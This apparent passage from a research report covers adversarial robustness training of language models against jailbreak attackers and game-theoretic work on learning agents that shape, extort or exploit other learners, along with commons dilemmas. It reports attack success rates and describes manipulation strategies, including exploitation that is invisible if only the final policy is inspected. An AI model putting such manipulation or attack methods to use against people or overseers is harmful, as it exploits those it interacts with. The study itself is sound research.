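A small $\varepsilon$ would therefore still be a useful guarantee. But a single prompt that always produces an answer with a score of −1 means that $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.5, however rarely anyone would think of that prompt. To show that $\varepsilon$ is small, developers would have to rule out every better attacker, and the Go experiments show how easily training can miss one. A low rate of harmful answers on a benchmark does not rule out such an attacker either, because the rate is an average over the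 prompts tried.

The guarantee also depends on the judge, since "safe" means the judge gives a score of at least 0. The game used in training differs from the one in the theorem by adding rewards for correct formatting and for preserving the intent of the original request, and a penalty for moving too far from a reference model.

Even at an exact equilibrium, the theorem limits only the average score for each prompt. If 95 per cent of the answers to a prompt scored 0.1 and the rest scored −1, the average would be 0.045, yet one answer in 20 would be harmful. Wen and colleagues avoid this with a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender gives its best answer to every prompt, including those the attacker never uses. Every answer it might give is then safe. This result follows from assuming a perfect defender that can always refuse, and the proof would work without an attacker. Wen and colleagues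 acknowledge that finding such an equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for language models.

Liu and colleagues likewise say that an exact equilibrium and zero harm are hard to achieve in practice, and their tests support this. They attacked the trained models with three methods that adapt to the models' answers. Against the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, two single-message methods each succeeded about 11 per cent of the time, down from 22 and 17 per cent before training. A third method, which spreads the attack over a conversation, still succeeded 66 per cent of the time, down from 76. The theorem does not cover this third method because the attacker in its game sends only one message.

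## Experiments in repeated games where agents shape each other's learning

An agent may also face opponents that, unlike the Go programs, are still learning. **Opponent shaping** means choosing one's own behaviour to steer another agent's learning. Much of this research aims to get self-interested agents to cooperate, so the "opponent" need not be an enemy.

### Why naive learners end up defecting

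A **naive learner** improves its own policy as if the other agent's policy were fixed. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of naive learners on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, cooperating lowers an agent's own score by 1 point and raises the other's by 2, so mutual cooperation gives each agent 1 point and mutual defection gives 0. The payoffs here and below are the paper's plus 2, which makes no difference to the learning. Each policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

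Over 50 runs, the naive learners ended with an average reward of 0.02 per round, which is almost complete defection. They valued future rewards highly, with a discount factor of 0.96, and tit-for-tat on both sides would have been an equilibrium. But a randomly chosen policy hardly reacts to what the other agent did, so an agent that cooperates with it loses a point and gets nothing in return. Each learner responds by cooperating less, and neither takes into account that it could give the other a reason to cooperate.

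### Deriving LOLA

Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), the method that Foerster and colleagues proposed, takes this possibility into account. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and $J_1$ and $J_2$ their expected returns. The first agent begins by working out the step that a naive opponent would take next, where $\eta$ is the opponent's learning rate:

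$$\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} J_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

It then evaluates its own return as if the opponent had already taken that step. For small steps,

$$J_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2) \approx J_1(\theta_1, \theta_2) + (\Delta\theta_2)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_2} J_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

The opponent's step depends on $\theta_1$, because the opponent is learning from the first agent's behaviour. Differentiating with respect to $\theta_1$ through that step gives LOLA's update, where $\delta$ is the agent's own learning rate:

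$$\delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1} J_1 + \delta\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2} J_1)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} J_2$$

The first term is the naive learner's update. The second multiplies how much the agent gains from a change in the opponent's policy by how much the agent's own policy affects that change. Foerster and colleagues leave out a further term, which arises because $\nabla_{\theta_2} J_1$ depends on $\theta_1$.

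A reduced version of the prisoner's dilemma shows the effect. Suppose the first agent cooperates with probability $a$ after the other agent cooperated and $b$ after it defected, while the other agent cooperates with probability $q$ in every round. Ignoring the first round and discounting, the first agent cooperates at the rate $p = aq + b(1-q)$, and the average payoffs are $J_1 = 2q - p$ and $J_2 = 2p - q$. The other agent's next step is then

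$$\Delta q = \eta\,[\,2(a-b) - 1\,]$$

so it learns to cooperate more only if $a$ exceeds $b$ by more than a half. If all three probabilities start at 0.5, a naive learner lowers $a$ and $b$ equally, with a gradient of −0.5 for each. LOLA's extra term adds $4\eta$ to the gradient for $a$ and subtracts $4\eta$ from the gradient for $b$. With $\eta$ above 0.125, the agent becomes kinder to a cooperator and harsher to a defector, which takes it towards tit-for-tat. With a smaller $\eta$, both probabilities still fall.

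In matching pennies, the extra term is $-\eta x$, where $x$ is the agent's deviation from an even mix. With $\eta = 0.1$, LOLA is identical to the regularised learner described earlier, which spirals in towards the equilibrium. In the repeated version of the game, Foerster and colleagues found equilibrium play in 98.8 per cent of cases with LOLA and in none with naive learning.

### What LOLA achieved

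In the prisoner's dilemma, pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time and averaged a payoff of 0.94 per round. When the agents estimated their gradients from sampled games, the figures were 66 per cent and 0.83. Foerster and colleagues also paired different types of learner with each other, including a second-order LOLA agent that models its opponent as an ordinary LOLA learner. The row agent's payoff comes first.

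| | Naive learner | LOLA | Second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.46, 0.72 | 0.54, 0.54 |
| **LOLA** | 0.72, 0.46 | 0.96, 0.96 | 0.86, 0.83 |

A naive learner gains by switching to LOLA whether its opponent is naive or uses LOLA. Its opponent gains too, although a LOLA agent earns more than a naive opponent. Second-order LOLA does worse against LOLA than ordinary LOLA does, which suggested that agents had no reason to look further ahead. Foerster and colleagues warned that they had compared only gradient-based learners, and that an adversary with a broader search might exploit LOLA, as a later method did.

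LOLA has several weaknesses. The agent needs to know its opponent's payoffs, learning rule and policy parameters, although it can fit a model of the policy to the opponent's observed actions if it doesn't know the parameters. It anticipates only one step of the opponent's learning. The second derivatives in its update are noisy when estimated from samples. When both agents use LOLA, each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner.

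### Making the assumptions consistent

The last of these weaknesses can leave both agents worse off than if they had not tried to shape each other. In the Tandem game, each agent picks a number and loses the square of the two numbers' sum, minus twice its own number. Two naive learners stop when the numbers add up to 1, and if the numbers are equal, neither agent loses anything. A LOLA agent raises its number because it expects the other to lower its own in response. With $\eta = 0.1$, two LOLA agents with equal numbers settle on a sum of 1.25, and each loses 0.31. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant".

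One could make each agent expect a LOLA opponent, then an opponent that expects a LOLA opponent, and so on. Willi and colleagues prove that this sequence can diverge, even in the Tandem game. Their method, Consistent LOLA, trains two neural networks to produce the agents' updates and penalises any difference between each update and the best shaping response to the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents earn close to the maximum possible for a pair if $\eta$ is high. When $\eta$ is low, agents trained with every method they tested ended up defecting, as expected from the reduced example above.

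Making agents' assumptions consistent does not eliminate the arrogance, which researchers had blamed on the mistaken assumption that the opponent is naive. Willi and colleagues prove that agents with consistent assumptions can also move away from the stable outcomes of the Tandem game. In Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and a crash is a disaster for both, agents using the approximate form of LOLA derived above crashed. Consistent agents and agents using an exact form of LOLA swerved when $\eta$ was high.

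LOLA is also sensitive to how a policy is represented. Two neural networks can behave identically but have different weights, and LOLA may then update them in different directions. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) changed only the coordinates of the five-probability policy and found that LOLA no longer learned tit-for-tat. With neural networks, it often settled on constant defection. This is a serious problem for an agent that has to model its opponent, because the agent can't tell from observed actions which of many equivalent sets of weights the opponent uses.

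"Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness" proposes penalising changes in behaviour instead of changes in weights. The agent looks for the policy that gives it the best result after the opponent responds, minus a penalty for how differently the new policy acts from the old one. It assumes that the opponent updates in the same way. In its ideal form, the update depends only on how the policies behave. It usually can't be computed exactly, but practical approximations learned reciprocal cooperation more reliably than LOLA, including when the agent used a fitted model of its opponent.

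### Shaping through estimated values

Predicting an opponent's weights is unnecessary if the agent can estimate which outcomes the opponent values. Two methods, LOQA and Advantage Alignment, take this approach. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, give the formula for the second. An action's advantage, $A$, is how much better it turns out than the policy's average in the same situation. Where an ordinary policy-gradient learner would use agent $i$'s own advantage at time $t$, Advantage Alignment uses

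$$A^i_t + \beta\gamma \sum_{j \neq i}\Big(\sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^i_k\Big) A^j_t$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\beta$ sets the strength of the shaping. The inner sum measures how well the game has gone for agent $i$ so far. If it has gone well, the agent learns to choose actions that benefit the others, and if it has gone badly, actions that hurt them.

For example, suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 2 for its partner, and $\beta\gamma$ is 0.5. If the agent's discounted past advantages add up to 2, the modified advantage is $-1 + 0.5 \times 2 \times 2 = 1$, so the agent becomes more likely to cooperate. If they add up to −2, the modified advantage is −3, so the agent becomes less likely to cooperate.

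Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) had little success reproducing these methods in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, they report that LOQA showed its published behaviour in one of three runs with the settings from its paper, and in none of three with the settings from its released code. Advantage Alignment failed in all six runs. No code was available for its prisoner's dilemma experiment, so Lee and colleagues rebuilt it, and a missing detail may explain the failures.

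### Learning over many of the opponent's updates

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, a method that doesn't need to predict the opponent's learning steps. It treats the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game. In each move, the agent chooses a policy, plays a complete repeated game with it, and lets the opponent learn from the result. After 100 moves, the opponent starts again from scratch. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then find the sequence of policies with the highest total return. This sequence can include policies that lose points at first but teach the opponent to behave in ways that earn the agent more later.

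The simpler Shaper method uses a single network whose memory carries over from one game to the next. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) presents Shaper as a special case of M-FOS and describes shaping as acting to manipulate another player's learning.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, correct a bias in how agents that shape others' learning assign credit. A naive learner usually updates after a batch of parallel games. In a batch of 16, an action in one game has only about a sixteenth of the influence on that update, but the updated policy then affects all 16 games. M-FOS gives too much weight to the current game and so tends to miss this delayed effect. The corrected method adds up the later returns from the entire batch.

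In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged 1.49 per round against a naive learner, which averaged −0.14. Lee and colleagues came within 0.04 of both figures when they repeated the experiment. M-FOS also learned to exploit LOLA. But *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that two M-FOS agents trained to shape each other learn to reciprocate. Lu and colleagues get this result by training each agent mostly against naive learners at first, then gradually more against the other M-FOS agent.

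### Extortion

When it plays naive learners, M-FOS discovers **extortion**, a type of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extortioner makes cooperation the other player's best reply while keeping the larger share of the gain. It needs to remember only the previous round, and can fix a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the start of the report, mutual defection gives each agent a payoff of 1. An agent can ensure that its long-run gain over this payoff is always three times the other agent's by cooperating with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after it alone cooperated, 7/26 after it alone defected, and 0 after mutual defection.

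| How often the other agent cooperates | Extortioner's average | Other agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

An agent that only maximizes its own score should always cooperate with the extortioner, even though it then gets 1.91 points a round while the extortioner gets 3.73. Refusing to cooperate lowers the agent's score by 0.91 a round and the extortioner's by 2.73, so refusing can still make sense if the extortioner is able to change. Lu and colleagues point out that an agent aware of this could punish extortion until it stopped. A naive learner never does this because it treats the extortioner's policy as fixed.

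If both agents follow this fixed strategy, they end up defecting forever, because neither cooperates after mutual defection. Extortion therefore works only against an agent that adapts.

### From mutual extortion to cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues explain how cooperation can still emerge among agents that extort. First, an agent trained against naive learners finds that extortion brings a higher payoff, so it moves away from constant defection. Second, when two extortioners meet and keep learning, both become more cooperative because each gets a higher payoff by cooperating more with the other. Third, training needs a mixture of opponents, because agents learn to extort against naive learners and move from extortion to cooperation against other shapers.

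Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, tested whether this works without separate naive learners and shapers. Their agents are small neural networks that remember the current game, so they can adjust to how the opponent plays even though their weights stay fixed until the game ends. This is called in-context learning. Because an agent adapts during a game, its opponent can steer it, while the slower changes to its weights can teach it to steer others.

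The agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies, each defined by five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating. The agent was not told which kind of opponent it had. Each agent maximised only its own return.

Weis and colleagues used two learning algorithms. One was a standard policy-gradient method called A2C. The other trained a network to predict the course of the game and simulated 15 rounds ahead before each move. Across ten random seeds, both algorithms led to cooperation between the learning agents. The researchers then changed one part of the set-up at a time:

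- When they told each agent at the start whether it faced another learner or a fixed strategy, and gave it the fixed strategy's probabilities, the learning agents ended up defecting against each other.
- When they removed the fixed strategies from the pool, the agents also ended up defecting.

The first result is surprising because better information about opponents destroyed cooperation. An agent that already knows its opponent's strategy doesn't need to infer it during the game, so it doesn't learn to adapt in the way that would let another learner influence it. The effect of the second change is harder to interpret for the predictive algorithm, because Weis and colleagues also replaced the games used to pretrain its network. A2C had no pretraining and failed in the same way, so the new pretraining games can't be the whole explanation.

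Weis and colleagues also reproduced the steps separately. Agents trained only against fixed strategies learned to find a good reply within a single game. The researchers then froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, earning about 0.9 per round with the predictive algorithm and 1.25 with A2C. Finally, two extortioners trained against each other and became cooperative. Cooperation was stable with the predictive algorithm, but some of the five A2C runs later fell back into defection, so the evidence for the mechanism is stronger for the predictive algorithm.

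Lee and colleagues rebuilt the earlier method of Meulemans and colleagues, for which no code was available. They confirmed that agents trained with it learned to shape naive learners, but they could not reproduce the reported cooperation in a mixed pool.

### A learned rule for learning

All these methods rely on either an update that researchers designed or a large network that contains both the policy and the way of changing it. Lee and colleagues instead searched for a separate learning rule, which they call a Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping (DUOS). After each match of 20 rounds, a small network computes how much to raise or lower each of the agent's five probabilities of cooperating. Its inputs are both sides' actions in that match and the agent's own rewards and payoff table. It has no access to the opponent's policy, payoffs or learning rule.

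Lee and colleagues trained the rule to maximise an agent's return over 100 matches, starting from a random policy. In the first stage, games against a copy got 40 per cent of the weight, games against naive learners got another 40 per cent, and games against near-constant cooperators and defectors got the rest. Six further rounds added opponents trained to exploit the current rule, much as policy-space response oracles add new policies to a pool.

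They then held tournaments of 50 matches per pairing. The table shows some of the results for the prisoner's dilemma with the 5, 3, 1 and 0 payoffs. LOLA here uses a fitted model of its opponent.

| Method | Average over all eight opponents | Against the naive learner | Against M-FOS | Against DUOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 2.18 | 3.96 | 1.73 | 2.93 (copy, not in the average) |
| LOLA | 1.96 | 2.90 | 1.53 | 2.76 |
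| Shaper | 1.94 | 3.53 | 1.35 | 2.13 |
| M-FOS | 1.91 | 3.88 | – | 2.00 |
| Naive learner | 1.64 | – | 1.08 | 0.90 |

DUOS came first in the prisoner's dilemma although it earned less than its opponent in six of eight pairings, because the score counts points, not wins. It would still lead without the naive learner to exploit, with an average of 1.93 against LOLA's 1.83. Of the four methods that played all five games in the study, DUOS had the highest average score, but it came first only in the prisoner's dilemma.

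Different shapers score poorly against each other. Mutual cooperation would score 3, but M-FOS and Shaper averaged about 1.4 against each other. DUOS and LOLA scored 2.58 and 2.76 when paired, but most other pairs of shapers scored closer to mutual defection than to mutual cooperation. A method's cooperation with copies of itself is therefore poor evidence that it will cooperate with a different method.

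DUOS cooperated with a copy of itself in 99.8 per cent of the final rounds, but its training rewarded both copies with the average of their two payoffs. This gave them a common interest and removed the temptation to gain at the other's expense, which defines the prisoner's dilemma. The choice is reasonable for a designer whose rule will often play against copies of itself, but the result doesn't show that selfish training alone produces cooperation. The agents of Weis and colleagues, and M-FOS agents trained on each other, are better evidence for that because each maximised its own reward.

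Lee and colleagues also trained new exploiters against the finished rule. They measured how much more an exploiter earned than a standard strategy against the same rule. This measure differs from the exploitability defined earlier. In matching pennies, training against exploiters had cut the margin from 0.376 to 0.144. In the prisoner's dilemma it fell from 0.106 to 0.078, a change small enough to be due to chance. As with the Go programs, a stronger exploiter might find more to exploit.

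### The risk of being easy to teach

The ability that lets equally capable agents cooperate also lets an agent exploit a simpler learner. By the last match against DUOS, the naive learner cooperated in 93 per cent of rounds and DUOS in 16 per cent. DUOS earned 4.39 per round. These figures imply that the naive learner earned about 0.57 per round, although it could have guaranteed itself 1 by always defecting.

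This is worse for the victim than the extortion that Press and Dyson described, where the victim at least earns more by cooperating than by refusing. DUOS achieves this by changing its policy as the victim learns. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS's final policy fixed from the start, the naive learner cooperated in only 14 per cent of rounds at the end, and DUOS earned 1.37. An observer who examined only the final policy would not see how DUOS had come to earn so much. In the report's terms, the victim's loss came from agent-induced feedback, because its own learning kept changing the policy it faced.

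Meulemans and colleagues cite earlier findings that adding one shaper to a group of naive learners often improves everyone's outcome. Foerster and colleagues' results fit this, as a naive learner earned 0.46 against LOLA and almost nothing against another naive learner. But the benefit is not guaranteed. In the original M-FOS experiment, and against DUOS in the tournament, the naive learner earned less than it would have from mutual defection. In the same tournament, it earned slightly more than the mutual defection payoff against M-FOS, and 1.57 against Shaper.

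Learning quickly makes an agent easier to steer. In LOLA's formula, the extra term is proportional to the opponent's learning rate $\eta$, so others gain more from shaping a fast learner. None of these experiments varied only the victim's learning rate, so they don't show how large the effect is in practice. A learner could limit its losses by returning to constant defection whenever its average payoff fell below what defection guarantees. This would protect it against the treatment it got from DUOS but not against ordinary extortion, which always leaves the victim slightly above that guaranteed payoff.

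Shapers can also harm each other. In the tournament's version of Chicken, both drivers score 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, it scores 1 and the other scores 4. M-FOS and Shaper each scored about 3.9 against a naive learner, which nearly always swerved. Against each other they mostly crashed, scoring 0.06 and 0.26. Lee and colleagues suggest that both had learned mainly to exploit because they had trained only against naive learners.

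DUOS faced the same problem when M-FOS pressured it to swerve in Chicken. A version of DUOS trained on the prisoner's dilemma refused to swerve and earned 0.11. A version trained on Chicken swerved and earned 0.98, but swerving to avoid a crash rewards the opponent for threatening one. An exploiter could gain 0.885 over the standard strategy against this version, compared with 0.020 against the version that refused to swerve.

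### Beyond two actions

Most of this evidence comes from games with two players, two actions and a memory of one round. Researchers often turn next to the Coin Game, in which two agents move around a grid of nine squares and collect red and blue coins. An agent gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Cooperation in this game requires a sequence of moves, and each agent has to infer from its partner's moves whether the partner is cooperating.

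Shaping still works in the coin game, but less reliably. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, naive learners took coins of either colour, while about 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour. That share fell to about 60 per cent when the agents had to model each other from observed behaviour. DUOS did not learn to shape in this game. Its rule could only scale an ordinary learning step, and it learned to leave the step almost unchanged.

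Exploitation has also been easier to reproduce than cooperation in these experiments. Using the original code, Lee and colleagues found that in two of three runs, M-FOS exploited naive learners even more than originally reported. The version meant to produce cooperation between two M-FOS agents reached its target in only one of three runs.

Duque and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment to a much larger simulation, in which five companies and three investors decide over 100 years how much to spend on limiting climate change. Advantage Alignment produced more total wealth than standard methods, with less spending on mitigation. However, under the simulation's original settings, selfish choices cost the group almost nothing, so Duque and colleagues created a dilemma by making mitigation 70 times more effective at reducing climate risk. Their result shows that shaping can work with several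 agents and continuous choices, but it doesn't show that real investors face the same incentives.

Larger settings also make the shaper's own training harder. M-FOS learned the prisoner's dilemma by training against millions of simulated opponents, each of which learned from scratch for 100 updates. A deployed agent can rarely restart its competitors, and may not meet the same one often enough to influence its learning. Language models could need less training, since they already adapt to what they read within a conversation. Researchers have begun to test shaping among them.

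## Simulations that vary the rules, resources and randomness of the environment

Agents can also affect one another through their shared environment, for example by using up a resource they all need. To study this, researchers keep the learning method fixed and change the simulated environment.

### Scarce apples and shared prey

In a payoff table, cooperating is a single move, but in a Markov game an agent has to learn a whole policy for cooperating or defecting, and one policy may be harder to learn than the other. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) used the term **sequential social dilemma** for a Markov game in which the choice between a cooperative and a defecting policy creates the same incentives as a game like the prisoner's dilemma or the stag hunt.

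In Gathering, the first game Leibo and colleagues studied, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a set time, which the researchers call the "cost of conflict". Firing earns no points, but the remaining agent then has the apples to itself. The agents were independent Q-learners with neural networks. After 40 million steps of training, they fired more often when apples grew back slowly and when removed agents stayed out for longer. A longer absence led to more attacks because it gave the attacker more time alone with the apples.

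In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal, and both receive a reward if they are close to it when it is caught. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger, or when a wolf could be further away and still receive the reward.

Leibo and colleagues then matched cooperative and defecting policies against each other and recorded the average payoffs in two-by-two tables. Most of the dilemmas they found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas, as were some in Wolfpack. Giving the agents larger neural networks had opposite effects in the two games, which could not have been predicted from the payoff tables alone. Agents with larger networks attacked more in Gathering, where aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and cooperated more in Wolfpack, where hunting together is harder than hunting alone.

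### How a shared stock collapses

Gathering's apples always grow back, but many resources recover more slowly as they run low. Suppose a fish stock $S$ can reach at most 100, and that in each round it grows by

$$0.4\,S\,(1 - S/100)$$

If the agents together catch a fraction $E$ of the stock in every round, the stock settles at $100(1 - E/0.4)$. It dwindles to nothing if they catch 40 per cent or more. With five agents, the long-run results are:

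| Fraction each agent catches | Total fraction | Stock settles at | Catch per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 20% | 50 | 2.00 |
| 5% | 25% | 37.5 | 1.88 |
| 6.7% | 33.3% | 16.7 | 1.11 |
| 8% | 40% | 0 | 0 |

The group gets its largest sustainable catch when each of the five agents catches 4 per cent of the stock. If one agent raises its fraction to 5 per cent, its own long-run catch rises by 0.38, while the other four lose 0.1 each. If the others stay at 4 per cent, its best response is to catch 12 per cent, which gives it 3.6 a round and leaves each of the others with 1.2. But if all five agents make this change at once, they catch 60 per cent of the stock and it collapses, even though each agent correctly calculated what it would gain if the others did not change.

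The agents create feedback through the environment, because what they catch now changes the stock they fish from later. Agents that adjust in small steps and look far ahead do better. Each stops at 6.7 per cent of the stock, the Nash equilibrium among constant fractions, but they catch 44 per cent less than they could have. Agents that care only about the next catch have no reason to stop even there, because taking a larger fraction of any given stock yields more fish now.

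A sole owner of the same stock would catch 20 per cent and receive 10 a round. It would have no reason to catch more because it alone would bear the loss.

### From plenty to depletion

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) produced this kind of collapse with learning agents in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. Their agents collect apples on a grid, and the chance that an apple regrows on an empty spot depends on how many apples remain within two squares.

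| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| 5 or more | 10% |

If the agents strip a patch completely, it stays bare until the 1,000-step episode ends. Each agent can also fire a beam that removes another from the game for 25 steps. An agent training alone learned to harvest sustainably. A group of independent learners went through three phases during training.

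Apples stayed plentiful for about the first 900 episodes because the agents, which had started by moving at random, were still poor at finding them, not because they were showing restraint. Each agent then became so efficient at harvesting that together they exhausted the stock about halfway through each episode. As a result, the group's harvest fell, at its lowest point, to less than half of what it had been when the agents acted at random.

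After about 1,500 episodes, the harvest began to recover and eventually slightly exceeded its original level. The agents had learned to shoot one another rather than to hold back. This reduced the number harvesting at any time and gave the apples a chance to regrow. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended.

They also tested what happens when agents can exclude others. When only one of twelve agents had the beam, it took over a territory, kept the apples there healthy and earned more than the others, who generally stripped the remaining area of apples. When every agent had a beam and walls divided the map into regions with one entrance each, the first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the rewards for a long time. On one such map, where one region was richer than the others, the other agents never caught up.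 On maps with more entrances or no walls, learning first gave no such advantage.

Exclusion therefore protected the resource but made the agents less equal. Late in training, an agent earned more with a policy that used the beam than with one that did not, whatever mix of policies the others had, so the only equilibrium was for everyone to use it. However, the group's average return was highest when seven agents did not use the beam.

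### The weight of the future and the severity of collapse

An agent that cares more about the future has more reason to protect a resource. In 2020, Wolfram Barfuss, Jonathan Donges and colleagues analysed how this affects a collective dilemma in which defection makes an environmental collapse more likely. They found that if the collapse is severe and distant enough, concern for the future can turn a tragedy of the commons into a coordination game, or even a game in which cooperating is best whatever the others do. Under other conditions, the tragedy remains even when agents care strongly about the future.

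Both results appear in an example where two agents play the prisoner's dilemma introduced at the start of the report. Each defection adds 10 percentage points to the chance that the environment collapses before the next round. After a collapse, both agents receive the same fixed payoff in every later round. The table shows the discount factor above which an agent does better by always cooperating than by always defecting.

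| Payoff per round after a collapse | With a partner that always cooperates | With a partner that always defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | Never |
| −2 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| −4 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

With a payoff of −2 after a collapse, an agent with a discount factor of 0.75 always defects. At 0.85, it does best to match its partner, as in the stag hunt. At 0.95, it cooperates even with a defector, because delaying the collapse is worth more than the point it gives up each round. If the payoff after a collapse is 0, even a very patient agent gains nothing by cooperating with a defector to delay the collapse, because it would also receive 0 a round for cooperating.

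In the experiments of Leibo and colleagues, by contrast, agents that gave more weight to the future defected more in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because attacking takes time and benefits the attacker only later, when it can collect apples undisturbed. More patient agents thus favour whichever behaviour has delayed benefits, whether that is conserving a resource or getting rid of a rival. The most patient agents in Gathering left each other alone only when apples were very abundant.

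### Agents that dislike inequality

Designers can also change what the agents want. Economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model of people who dislike unequal outcomes, which Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, extended to Markov games. In its single-round form, agent $i$ with reward $r_i$ among $N$ agents has the utility

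$$r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0)$$

The penalty weighted by $\alpha$ resembles envy of those who have more, and the one weighted by $\beta$ resembles guilt towards those who have less. In a Markov game, rewards arrive at different times, so agents compare running totals in which older rewards count for less.

The best results came with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, which weight envy 100 times as heavily as guilt. If one of five agents has 10 apples and the others have 2 each, guilt lowers the leader's utility by 0.4, while envy lowers each other agent's utility by 10. Each point the leader loses to a fine raises an envious agent's utility by 1.25, even though that agent gets no apples from it.

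Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in two games where agents could fine each other. In Harvest, apples regrow faster when more apples remain nearby, as in Perolat and colleagues' experiment. In Cleanup, waste collects in a separate area and stops apples from growing, so some agents have to leave the apples and clean. Ordinary selfish learners did badly in both games.

Guilt substantially raised the group's harvest in Cleanup, but only if enough agents had it. In Harvest, it helped a little when all five agents had it. Envy did not help in Cleanup, but it worked well in Harvest, even when only one agent in five was envious, because that agent fined the others for taking too much. The timing of these penalties matters because guilt or a fine follows soon after an agent overharvests, whereas the damage to the apples appears much later and is hard for a learner to trace back to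 its cause.

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) changed the rules that agents enforce on each other and found that even rules with no direct purpose can help agents learn to enforce and comply with rules.

### Binding contracts and side payments

An agent that can commit to transferring some of its reward can change another agent's incentives without changing what either of them values. In 2022, Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell added binding contracts to Markov games, letting agents agree before play to transfer rewards to each other under stated conditions. They proved that every subgame-perfect equilibrium (one that remains an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards) maximises the group's total reward if agents can observe the full state and choose from a rich enough set of contracts. In experiments that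 included small payoff tables and simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource, standard learning algorithms also reached good outcomes for the group.

In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the contract could require an agent that defects against a cooperator to give the cooperator 2.5 points. The defector then gets 2.5 points instead of 5, which is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. The cooperator gets 2.5 instead of 0, which is more than the 1 it would get by also defecting. Each agent now does best by cooperating whatever the other does, so both get 3 points instead of 1.

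The contract removes the risk of betrayal but doesn't determine how the agents share the gain. An agent that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer could demand almost 2 points a round in return for signing, and the other would still do slightly better than under mutual defection. The simulation also enforces every contract perfectly and without using any resources, which real agents can't count on.

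Agents can make side payments without agreeing on them in advance. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), agents learn which rewards to offer other learning agents. These payments may not lead to mutual cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent could defect in every round and pay its partner 1.1 points whenever the partner cooperates. The partner earns 1.1 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates, and the payer keeps 3.9 of its 5 points. Both do better than under mutual defection, but the payer takes nearly all of the gain, as an extortioner would.

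### How the designer's numbers create or remove a dilemma

Whether a simulated world contains a dilemma at all can depend on a single number. In the climate simulation of Duque and colleagues, the chance of each kind of harmful event in year $t$ is

$$P_t = \frac{\mu t}{1 + \lambda U_t} + P_0$$

where $U_t$ is everything the companies have spent on mitigation so far, $\lambda$ is how effective that spending is, and $\mu$ and $P_0$ are constants. The companies can therefore reduce the environment risk that all of them face, though not below $P_0$. Even with the most effective mitigation, the chance of at least one harmful event in the final year remains 48 per cent.

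Duque and colleagues prove, for a simplified version, that the incentives differ across three ranges of $\lambda$. Suppose each dollar a company spends on mitigation saves $b$ dollars for each of five companies, including itself. If $b$ is below 0.2, the spending costs the group more than it saves, so nobody should mitigate. If $b$ is above 1, each company gains by mitigating even if the others don't. There is a social dilemma only when $b$ is between these values.

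In the original simulation, mitigation was so ineffective that outcomes hardly changed even when investors cared about almost nothing but companies' environmental scores. With one company and one investor, mitigation rose sharply once $\lambda$ was about 30 times its original value. Duque and colleagues used 70 times the original value for the full simulation, but a different value could have made the dilemma disappear.

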